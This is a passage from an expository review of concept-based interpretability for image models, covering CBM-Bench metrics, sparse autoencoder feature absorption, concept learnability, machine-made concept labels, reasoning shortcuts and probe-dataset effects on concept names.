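Marconato and colleagues distinguish properties that are correlated but can change independently from properties where changing one changes the other. A man can put on a necktie without growing a beard, so if the two are correlated in a set of photographs, the correlation comes from who is in the photographs. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives "bald" and "beard" as another example of a correlation caused by biased sampling. But heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and people who know this would be confused by a concept of temperature that had no connection with colour, because that connection is part of what temperature means to them.

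Correlations can also be useful when they aren't part of the meaning. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat and black underparts, so correcting a model's prediction about the crown also provides evidence about the other parts. A standard bottleneck model doesn't use that evidence. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) assumes that each image belongs to one of several unlabelled "latent classes", each with a typical combination of concepts. Correcting one concept makes the classes that match the correction more likely, which updates the predictions for the other concepts.

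For example, suppose there are two equally likely classes of bird. A black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. Before any correction, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. Once a birdwatcher confirms a black crown, the probability of the first class rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

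On CUB, this model identified 72.4% of the species correctly, compared with 67.3% for a standard model with hard concepts. The gains on two collections of everyday images were smaller, about 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points. The gain on CUB is probably inflated, because the dataset's species-level labels make the correlations stronger than they are in the photographs. The method could also mislead a birdwatcher who has an unusual bird with a black crown and a white throat, since correcting the model's prediction for the crown would make its prediction for the throat less accurate.

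The two positions can be reconciled because they suit different jobs. A model that has to predict concepts from a shadowy photograph should use all it has learned about which concepts occur together. An auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on neckties or on beards needs to separate the two concepts. If they always occur together in the data, adjusting the vectors cannot reliably separate them, and the auditor needs new photographs, such as ones of bearded men without ties.

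### Measuring distinctness with CBM-Bench

Researchers usually judge bottleneck models by how accurately they predict labels and concepts, which doesn't show whether the concepts are distinct. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures and applies them to eleven models.

Six of the models are supervised, meaning they learn from concept labels. Three pass on hard (yes-or-no) concepts: an autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another, and two stochastic models, which learn how concepts vary together. The other three use soft concepts: the original design of Koh and colleagues, a CEM, and a "minimal" model trained to discard extra information.

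The five unsupervised models find their own concepts. DN-CBM (Rao and colleagues' discover-then-name model), MSAE and CFM use sparse autoencoders. D-CBM clusters pieces of images, and SALF-CBM uses CLIP to locate concepts in an image.

The benchmark uses three datasets with labels for concepts and outlines of where they appear. PartImageNet has coarse parts, such as "quadruped head" and "car body". Pascal-Part has finer ones, and the researchers kept only its images with a single annotated object. The ranges below cover the supervised models:

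| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts | Semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 46–52% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 42–45% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 34–40% |

#### Purity

Purity measures whether each labelled concept matches one of the model's concepts much better than any other. The first step is to calculate the variation of information (VI), which is how much uncertainty remains about each of two variables once the other is known. Identical variables have a VI of 0. The benchmark then calculates

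agreement = 1 / (1 + VI)

purity = average of (best agreement − second-best agreement)

Suppose "red crown" has a VI of 0.25 with its own predictor and 1 with the next closest predictor. The agreements are 0.8 and 0.5, so this concept contributes the difference, 0.3. If the model has a second, equally good predictor of red crowns, the contribution is 0.

Hard concepts had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets. Some of the difference may come from the measure, because a continuous score can take many values, which increases its VI with a yes-or-no label even when the score predicts the label perfectly. Rounding the score first avoids this.

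All the models had lower purity on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, which Alshami and colleagues attribute to the datasets. The annotations support this. Pascal-Part has separate concepts for left and right eyes, which appear in 932 and 933 training images, and for left and right ears, which appear in 842 and 844. If the left and right parts mostly appear in the same images, even a perfect model would get a low purity score for them.

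Rare concepts also lower purity. When two unrelated concepts each occur in half of the images, a perfect model has a purity of 0.67 (with VI in bits). When each occurs in 1%, purity can't exceed about 0.14, because both concepts are absent from most images and their labels usually match. Purity is therefore better for comparing models on one dataset than for comparing datasets.

Purity can also reduce accuracy. On PartImageNet, the hard models were right only about 10% of the time. The concepts themselves limited accuracy, since even a classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12%. The soft models must have got the rest of their accuracy from information beyond the yes-or-no concepts, and they did leak more in the benchmark. On CUB, hard concepts barely reduced accuracy.

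#### Semantic coherence

Semantic coherence measures whether a concept points to similar things in different images. A heatmap method marks the regions of each image that most influenced the concept. DINOv2, an existing vision model, turns each image's marked regions into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. If the heatmaps for "striped wing" always mark striped wings, the score should be high.

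The supervised models scored between 34% and 52%, with little difference between models on the same dataset. It's hard to know how bad 50% is without knowing what the correctly outlined parts would score. A high score wouldn't guarantee a precise concept, since a concept that always highlights the whole bird would also look consistent. The benchmark's localisation tests suggest that the highlighted regions are often too broad.

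The unsupervised models also had low coherence. MSAE had the highest average, but its individual concepts ranged from completely incoherent to highly coherent, so the average is a poor guide to any one concept.

#### Two measures of polysemanticity that disagree

The benchmark measures polysemanticity in two ways, both using the 15 images that most activate a concept. Concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), an earlier measure, has a vision-language model describe the highlighted regions in short phrases, and more varied phrases give a higher score. The benchmark also introduces the visual polysemanticity score (VPS), which converts the regions into DINOv2 vectors and checks whether they form separate clusters. A concept counts as polysemantic if its clusters are distinct enough, and the VPS is the proportion of polysemantic concepts.

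CPE ranks MSAE and CFM among the most polysemantic models, while VPS ranks them as the least. Alshami and colleagues trust VPS because earlier user studies had found these models' concepts easy to interpret. They point out that language can miss fine visual distinctions and that CPE depends on how one cuts out the regions.

They also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. The correlation with human judgments was 0.51 for VPS and 0.18 for CPE. That favours VPS, but the paper gives p-values of 0.023 for VPS and 0.002 for CPE. These can't both be right if the correlations come from the same 60 concepts, because the stronger correlation should have the smaller p-value. A correlation of 0.51 also leaves plenty of disagreement between VPS and people. One likely reason is that VPS treats a difference in appearance as a difference in meaning, so a concept for "dog" might form two clusters if half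 of its images show faces and half show whole bodies.

VPS also depends on how distinct the clusters must be. Few concepts in any model count as polysemantic under a strict threshold, but under a lenient one, the share on a collection of everyday photographs was 33% for CFM, 38% for D-CBM, 39% for MSAE, 62% for DN-CBM and 65% for SALF-CBM. So even in the best model, a reader might find that a third of the concepts have more than one meaning. The models also use different image encoders, so it is hard to attribute all of the difference to how they find concepts.

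#### Dictionary disentanglement

The last measure applies only to sparse autoencoders and looks for features that point in similar directions:

disentanglement of a feature = 1 − (average positive cosine similarity to all other features)

All three autoencoders scored close to 1, and the researchers conclude that their dictionaries contain little redundancy. The measure is too weak to show this. DN-CBM and MSAE each have 6,144 features, so even if every feature had one exact copy, the average score would fall by at most 1/6,143, or about 0.0002. Comparing each feature only with its nearest neighbour would be a better test for duplicates.

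### Features that split, absorb one another or disappear

Sparse autoencoders have further problems with distinctness, which researchers have studied mostly in language models. One is feature splitting, in which a broad feature such as "mathematics" may split into "algebra", "geometry" and others as the dictionary grows. This might be useful, but it means the size of the dictionary partly determines which concepts an analyst finds.

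*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse version of this problem, called feature absorption. Some features seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but failed on certain words for no obvious reason. For example, a feature for "starts with S" might ignore the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" already encodes its first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes training to favour a "bird" feature that is inactive for finches. Suppose a network represents "bird" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for a finch, so a finch has the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild these with a "bird" feature and a "finch" feature, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. Or it can leave the "bird" feature inactive and use one feature that points diagonally, with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second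 has the smaller penalty.

That feature means "bird, unless it's a finch", a contrived category like "grue". A person who looked only at the images that activate it would name it "bird". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of autoencoders, and changing their size or sparsity wasn't enough to remove it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question whether there is a correct dictionary. When they inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing something. But the large dictionary's features weren't basic units either, since a second autoencoder, trained on the feature directions of the first, split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

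Retraining an autoencoder can also change its dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data and varied only the random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. The older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more stable than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest ones.

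Other researchers have redesigned the autoencoder in response. The Matryoshka version, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. The smallest must rebuild the activations by itself, so it needs a "bird" feature that also activates on finches. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. MSAE and CFM are both Matryoshka autoencoders, which fits their good results on VPS.

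*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reduces this instability by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which stops features from drifting into regions with no data. The resulting dictionaries varied much less between runs, and a version with a slightly looser constraint reconstructed the activations about as well as the best alternatives. Two analysts need this stability to agree on a model's concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts are right, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

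Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose both suggest treating a dictionary as a useful description of the model rather than a list of its true parts. This is reasonable for splitting, because "bird" and "finch" can both be correct. But it doesn't make absorption acceptable, because the name is then wrong for some inputs and the reader has no warning.

### How fine should the concepts be?

A set of concepts can be too coarse or too fine for its task, and the benchmark's datasets include examples of both. PartImageNet is too coarse because "quadruped head" applies equally to every breed of dog. Pascal-Part separates left eyes from right eyes, which rarely helps to tell a cat from a sheep.

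A sensible rule is to make a distinction only if it matters to the model's predictions and the reader can see it. If swapping "red crown" for "red throat" never changes a finch classifier's answer, then "red on the head or throat" is enough. If the swap does change the answer, merging the two concepts would hide a difference that affects its predictions. When the model depends on a distinction that the reader can't see, the reader needs either training to see it or a warning that the explanation is incomplete.

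A hierarchy of concepts removes the need to choose a single level of detail. A reader can start with "bird" and look at finer concepts only where the broad one doesn't explain the prediction. Contrast then matters mainly between concepts at the same level, such as "finch" and "wren", because "finch" is supposed to overlap with "bird".

But someone still has to design the hierarchy. CFM arranges its 8,192 features in six groups, and its designers chose the group sizes, from 65 in the first to 4,442 in the last. The first 65 may not be the broad categories a person would choose, and a finer feature may not belong under the broad one a reader would expect. An explanation also still has to start at some level of the hierarchy.

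## Can a model learn the concepts reliably?

The model must be able to recognise the concepts in an explanation, whatever the explanation's level of detail. Explaining the label "bedroom" with the concept "bed" assumes that the model learned to recognise beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. If beds are harder for the model to learn than bedrooms, it may well recognise bedrooms in some other way, which makes the explanation doubtful.

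### Are concepts easier to learn than classes?

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how learnable concepts and classes are. For scenes, they compared the concepts in Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection, with the 365 scene classes in the Places365 dataset. For birds, they compared CUB's 112 concepts with its 200 species. To test each concept, they fitted a linear predictor to the activations of ResNet18, a standard network trained on ImageNet. The class scores came from the models that the concepts are supposed to explain, which were trained to recognise those classes.

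Rare things are harder to pick out than common ones, so the researchers used a measure called normalised average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that really contain the concept. The normalised version calculates it as if every concept and class were equally common:

normalised precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Here r is the share of images with the concept that the predictor finds, f is the share of images without it that the predictor wrongly flags, and b is the assumed frequency, which was 1/365 for scenes and 1/200 for birds. Suppose a predictor finds half of the beds and wrongly flags 1% of the other images. Its precision is 85% if beds appear in a tenth of the images, but only 12% if they appear in 1 of every 365. The final score averages the precision over stricter and looser thresholds.

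| Comparison | Median score for concepts | Median score for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB concepts, CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

The concept scores are not as bad as they look, since random guessing would get about 0.3% for scenes and 0.5% for birds. But the classes were clearly easier to learn than the concepts.

A class could still have a good explanation if the few concepts in that explanation were easy to learn. To test this, the researchers picked ten scene classes at random and used an existing method to find the five most important concepts for each. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All five concepts for "kitchen" also scored lower than the class itself. Across the ten classes, 36 of the 50 concepts were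 harder to learn than the class they were meant to explain. Some of the easier concepts were odd choices, such as "shanties" for the inside of a shop.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. They call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

### Can a model use a concept it detects badly?

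"Necessary" is too strong, because the comparison was uneven. Whole networks were trained to recognise the classes, while each concept got a single linear layer and sometimes little more than ten positive examples. The researchers also tried activations from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, so the choice of network isn't the main problem. A fairer test would fit linear predictors for both concepts and classes to the same activations, with the same number of examples.

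The answer also depends on the measure. For 32 fairly common concepts, the same paper reports an average ROC AUC above 85%. ROC AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, so guessing would get 50%. By this measure, the network's activations carry a good deal of information about these concepts.

A class can also be easier to recognise than any of the concepts that identify it. Suppose each bathroom photograph shows four fixtures, and a network detects each one half of the time, independently of the others. It will detect at least one fixture in 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94% of bathroom photographs. If it rarely detects fixtures in other photographs, it can recognise bathrooms well even though it misses each fixture half of the time.

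By contrast, small error rates add up when a label requires every concept to be right. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to check completed Sudoku boards, using one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. If each concept is wrong 1% of the time, about 24% of valid boards have at least one error. At 3%, it's 56%. Blurring the images made each concept only a few points less accurate, but it raised the share of boards with an error from a quarter to more than half. The share of boards that a standard bottleneck model could label while staying 99% accurate on them fell from 80% to 59%. So no single level of reliability makes a concept good enough.

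Finally, a network can store a concept in a form that a particular probe misses. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained models to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. Whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat helped to determine its type, but the training pictures included only six of the ten kinds of foot. The researchers then probed the concept vectors of a concept embedding model. A probe trained on robots with the familiar feet was 30% to 90% accurate at recognising the shape of unfamiliar feet, while a probe trained on the unfamiliar feet was 99% accurate. The concept vectors therefore contained the information, although the model itself made little use of it.

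Low learnability is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong. It is also a reason to test whether the model uses the concepts, for instance by erasing them from the activations.

### Errors in the labels

A concept can also look hard to learn because its labels are wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed the ten datasets used most often to develop concept bottleneck models in 123 papers published since 2020. Six have noisy concept labels, five have missing ones, and eight include subjective concepts, which careful annotators could judge differently. CUB, by far the most popular dataset, appears in 72 of the papers and has all three problems.

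Missing labels are easy to mishandle. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, some findings are "not mentioned". Counting these findings as absent teaches the model that some visible abnormalities are normal.

CUB's species-level labels cause a different problem. A crow is labeled as having black wings even when its wings are hidden, so a predictor that looks only for black wings will be marked wrong. This may be part of why CUB's concepts scored so badly on general ImageNet activations, while bottleneck models trained on CUB match the labels well, since they can rely on the species.

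### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models are a cheap alternative to human annotators. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures how well three of them reproduce the existing concept labels. The three models are CLIP, Grounding DINO (which looks for the object or part that a phrase describes) and LLaVA (which answers questions about an image). The test used CUB, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Shapes3d (computer-generated pictures of simple coloured objects).

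| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The first number is precision, and the second is recall, the share of true cases that the annotator found.

All three models did worst on Shapes3d, although its concepts, such as "red" and "sphere", are very simple. Only about 14% of the labels in that dataset are positive, so LLaVA's precision of 13% is no better than random labelling. The researchers suspect that the artificial pictures are too unlike the photographs these models were trained on. If so, how simple a concept seems to a person is a poor guide to whether a model can label it.

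Grounding DINO's result on CUB, 97% precision and 90% recall, is suspiciously good. Crowdworkers agreed with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time, so a detector using only the image would probably struggle to reach those scores, though agreement is a different measure from precision and recall. It would be worth checking whether information about the species entered the process.

The study then trained bottleneck models on machine-made labels. Every model used the human-written concept list, so bad concept choices couldn't explain the results. The label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues was almost as good as a model trained on the true concept labels at deciding whether a Shapes3d picture contained a red pill-shaped object. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96, compared with 0.99. But its concepts were far less accurate. The study reports an area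 under the ROC curve of 0.31 for them, which would be worse than guessing, while a later paper from the same group reports 0.72 for the same model and dataset. The two papers must have calculated the figure differently, but both results are far below the 0.99 of the model trained on true labels.

### Repairing machine labels with a few human ones

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vision-language model can be wrong about individual images and still place similar images close together. If so, researchers can spread a few trustworthy labels to neighbouring images.

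Their method takes each image's vector from CLIP, or from the vision model DINOv3, and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the concepts. A Gaussian process predicts the value at a new point from the labelled points, and gives more weight to those nearby. The similarity between two images is proportional to

exp(−distance² / 2ρ²)

where ρ sets how far a label's influence reaches. With ρ = 1, an image at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.61, and an image at a distance of 3 has a similarity of 0.01. The process also estimates its own uncertainty, which is greatest where there are no labelled images nearby. The researchers use this to choose which concepts a person should label next. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the estimated concepts.

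The hybrid models used human labels for 340 training images, which is 0.7% of the training data for Shapes3d and 7% for CUB. The table shows F1 scores for the concepts, including scores for VLG-CBM, which gets its labels from Grounding DINO, and for Derma, a collection of skin-lesion photographs.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
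| Standard bottleneck, 340 images labelled | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Label-free model | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Hybrid with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Hybrid with DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The hybrid models beat both machine-labelled models on every dataset. They were also much better calibrated: when they gave a concept a 70% probability, it was present about 70% of the time. Their calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with at least 0.14 for the machine-labelled models and at least 0.32 for the fully labelled ones. Good calibration helps a reader who has time to check only the doubtful concepts.

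Some of the hybrid's performance comes from the image vectors and the human labels rather than the Gaussian process. With DINOv3 vectors, a plain linear predictor trained on the same number of labelled images did about as well or better on CelebA and Derma. The standard bottleneck models also use a different network, so the hybrid's lead over the fully labelled model on CUB doesn't mean that fewer labels are better. The "human" labels for CUB are again the dataset's species-level ones. Still, labelling a few hundred images by hand seems worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise rely entirely on machine-made labels.

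### Tests where the right concepts are known

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of its design, its labels or its list of concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by using robot pictures, in which a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. They could therefore change the concepts and labels while keeping the task the same. The table shows how often two kinds of model identified the type correctly, before and after someone replaced every concept value with the true one. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution to account for uncertainty.

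| Concepts | Standard bottleneck | After correction | ProbCBM | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 12 that annotators would list from the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
| 12 written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 83.0% | 68.7% |
| 12 single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 84.9% | 71.2% |

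An ordinary network without concepts got 88%. Only the concepts in the true rule allowed a corrected model to do better.

The annotators' list fell short because it named the six kinds of foot in the training pictures instead of the broader "pointy" and "flat". For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, the correct label for all six is "no". With every concept corrected, the standard model was right about 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others, so more accurate labels couldn't have fixed the problem.

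Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the labels for ProbCBM, but not for the standard model, whose design also changes because the researchers switched to its label-free version for machine-made labels. With CLIP's labels, ProbCBM scored 4 points lower before correction and 12 points lower after it. Correcting the concepts made ProbCBM worse, mainly because it relied on extra information in its concept scores, which a correction removes. Fictional robots are probably a hard case for CLIP, as Shapes3d was, but the researchers saw the same drop on two real datasets.

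The pictures were too coarse to show whether the robot had knees, so that concept was impossible to learn, even though it was part of the true rule. The advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues implies leaving it out of the explanation. When the researchers forced the standard model to ignore knees, it became more accurate without corrections. But correcting all its concepts then added only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 for the model that kept knees, so after correction it was the less accurate of the two.

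So the advice suits explanations of what a model does on its own. Such explanations can also start from concepts the network has already learned. De Santis and colleagues take this approach and report that it improves concept predictions. In a bottleneck model that people will correct, a concept the model can't detect may be the most worth keeping, provided a person can find out its value and the model marks its own prediction as unreliable.

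Errors by the person correcting the concepts matter too. Skirzyński and colleagues compared corrections from a simulated expert with corrections from a language model. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%, because its corrections about knees were guesses. A high average accuracy across concepts can therefore hide a failure on the most important one.

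### Are natural concepts easier to learn?

Learnability was also one of the five design criteria for human concepts. Douven argues in *The Rationality of Vagueness* that concepts must be learnable because a creature has to be able to use them soon after birth. If the account is right, natural concepts should be easier to learn than artificial ones, and researchers can test this on a computer.

In *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, Szymanik describes an experiment in which simple neural networks learned the colour names of artificial languages. The networks learned convex colour categories more easily than non-convex ones. This result doesn't show whether natural categories are easier to learn than other convex ones.

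Douven has since run a stricter test with two standard models of concept learning. One compares a new colour with a prototype of each category, and the other compares it with every example it has stored. The unnatural categories in this test were convex too, so convexity couldn't explain any difference. Both models still learned the natural colour categories more easily.

The learners had an average of about 165 labelled colour chips, so the result doesn't show that natural concepts can be learned from only a few examples. They also started with a colour space that matched human judgments of similarity. A neural network has to develop its own space from its training data, and natural concepts should be easier for it to learn only if that space roughly matches those judgments too.

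## Does a named concept mean the same thing inside the model?

A model can match a concept's labels closely and still respond to something else. For example, it can match CUB's "black wings" labels by recognising crows.

### Why examples don't settle a meaning

Philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). Räz argues that methods for finding concepts in networks mostly work from small samples of the extension. TCAV users define "striped" with a few striped pictures, and people who name a unit by hand look at the image regions that activate it most. In both cases, the examples fit more than one meaning.

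Suppose a unit in a scene classifier responds to aeroplanes in pictures of airfields and hangars. Naming the unit "aeroplane" may be a mistake, because the same regions also show shiny tubes with horizontal bars, and the unit may be responding to those. More photographs of aeroplanes won't settle the question if they show shiny tubes too. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that observing when people use a word can't determine what it refers to. The problem is milder for a network, because we can show it a polished pipe or a wooden aeroplane and see whether the unit responds.

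Automatic naming can also go wrong when the right label isn't available. Network Dissection picks the best match from a fixed list of labels, so if the list contains "aeroplane" but not "shiny tube", it can't return "shiny tube" even when that is the right answer. Philosophers of science call this the "bad lot" argument.

Räz thinks that combining several methods and using synthetic images would solve part of the problem.

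### What alignment requires

Marconato and colleagues call a model's concepts aligned with a person's if names can pass from one to the other without changing their meaning. In the simplest case, the person understands some properties G of the input, and each can change without affecting the others. The model calculates concept values M. The two are aligned if every concept value has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gπ₍ⱼ₎, Nⱼ)

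Here π(j) picks out the one human concept that belongs to the model's concept j, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the function that links them. There are two conditions:

- While the matching human concept stays fixed, Mⱼ doesn't change, whatever happens to the other properties.
- As the matching human concept increases, the average value of Mⱼ always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which means that each of the model's concepts carries information about at most one human concept. The second condition makes alignment stricter. Suppose the human concept is an object's size, on a scale from 1 to 4, and two models represent it like this:

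| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Both values depend only on size, so both models are disentangled, but only model A is aligned. If someone gradually enlarged the object, model B's value would fall, rise and fall again, so they would struggle to recognise it as size.

Alignment also differs from concept accuracy, which covers only the inputs in a test set. If the birds with grey wings in the test set are exactly the ones with grey tails, a detector of grey tails gets 100% accuracy for "grey wings". But it fails the first condition, because changing the tail's colour changes its answer. Debole and colleagues point out that whenever concepts are misaligned, one can find or construct an input on which the person and the model disagree, such as a red apple that the model classifies as orange. An ordinary test set may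 not contain such an input.

The definition is relative to a particular person. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", a medical term that may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Even a familiar name can mislead a reader if the people who labelled the data used it differently.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Misalignment is especially hard to detect when the training data has labels for the final answer but not for the concepts. Researchers have studied this in neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts concepts and fixed logical rules turn those concepts into the final answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts.

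*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example from driving, where a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels red lights "pedestrian" and pedestrians "red light" still makes the right decision every time, so training on every possible combination of lights and pedestrians wouldn't correct it.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) warns that the mistake matters once the two concepts call for different actions. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance would stop at red lights and drive on towards pedestrians.

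*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Swapping "red light" and "pedestrian" leaves the stopping rule unchanged, so a network can't learn from the rule which is which. Some rules do determine the concepts if there is enough data. For example, a network might learn to recognise handwritten digits only from the sums of pairs. If every pair with a 2 or a 4 contains one of each, the network can swap the two and still get every sum right. A single example of 2 + 2 = 4 rules out the swap, because the network would answer 8. But if the label says only whether the sum is odd or even, no amount of data is enough. A network could swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on up to 8 with 9. It would then read 3 + 5 as 2 + 4, and both sums are even.

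*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, labels for the final answer aren't enough to identify the correct concepts. Adding a few concept labels can help a lot. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image of each digit is enough to distinguish the correct concepts from others that fit the final answers equally well.

Standard concept bottleneck models learn from many concept labels, so they are much less likely to swap two concepts in this way. But the labels only constrain a model on images like those in its training data, and on those images a detector of grey tails may still fit the labels for grey wings.

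### One neuron, two names

Post-hoc methods use a probe dataset to name concepts, so the names could depend on which dataset researchers choose. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this on one scene classifier with ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), two parts of the Broden collection.

The researchers used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons twice, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal, and 60 of the neurons received very different names. Some of the other pairs were close, such as "plant" and "potted plant". One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and another was labeled "washer" and "bicycle". The neurons were identical in both tests, so at least one name in each of these mismatched pairs must be wrong or incomplete. Some neurons may respond to several things, but when the researchers checked a neuron's second name against the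 first dataset, it usually scored below the method's threshold. The "bad lot" problem probably contributes too, since each dataset has its own list of names.

The researchers also trained TCAV vectors on each dataset for 32 fairly common concepts, and the vectors detected these concepts reasonably well. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock".

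Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the low similarity comes from the datasets' different contents. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. But two vectors with low similarity may still detect the same thing, because a network's activations have many dimensions and quite different directions can separate the same pictures. Testing each vector on the other dataset's images would be more informative. Comparing vectors trained on two halves of one dataset would also help, by showing how much of the difference is noise.

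The explanations also changed with the probe dataset. A simpler method, which explains each class as a weighted sum of concepts, linked "ice hockey arena" to grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but to plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is good advice, but it won't separate concepts that always occur together in both datasets.

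### Where the evidence lies

If "red crown" means the same thing to a model as to a birdwatcher, its prediction of that concept should depend on the bird's crown. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* calls this property locality and finds that models can lack it even when the training data contains no shortcuts.

Concepts that occur together are evidence for one another, so using the rest of the image could be an advantage. According to the paper, however, this threatens the separation between concepts and labels. If a model infers black wings from the fact that the bird is a crow, explaining the label "crow" by the black wings is circular.

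Alshami and colleagues measure location in CBM-Bench with the energy pointing game (EPG). A heatmap method marks the pixels that raised a concept's score, and the EPG calculates how much of this evidence falls inside the concept's outline:

EPG = (positive evidence inside the outline) / (all positive evidence)

If the evidence for "dog's head" adds up to 10 units and 4 of them fall on the head, the score is 0.4.

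The models scored badly even though most predicted at least 95% of concepts correctly. The exception was the "minimal" model, which predicted 72% correctly on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. The table gives the range across six supervised models for three heatmap methods. The second column is the score of a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image, calculated from the average sizes of the outlines in the benchmark.

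| Dataset | Even spread | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.12 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

On Pascal-Part, the models did little better than the even spread. Scores look best on CUB, but the benchmark's outlines for CUB cover whole birds, so a high score shows only that the evidence is on the bird, not that it's on the right part. According to Grad-CAM, most of the evidence for concepts such as wing colour was in the background.

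### Can the heatmaps be trusted?

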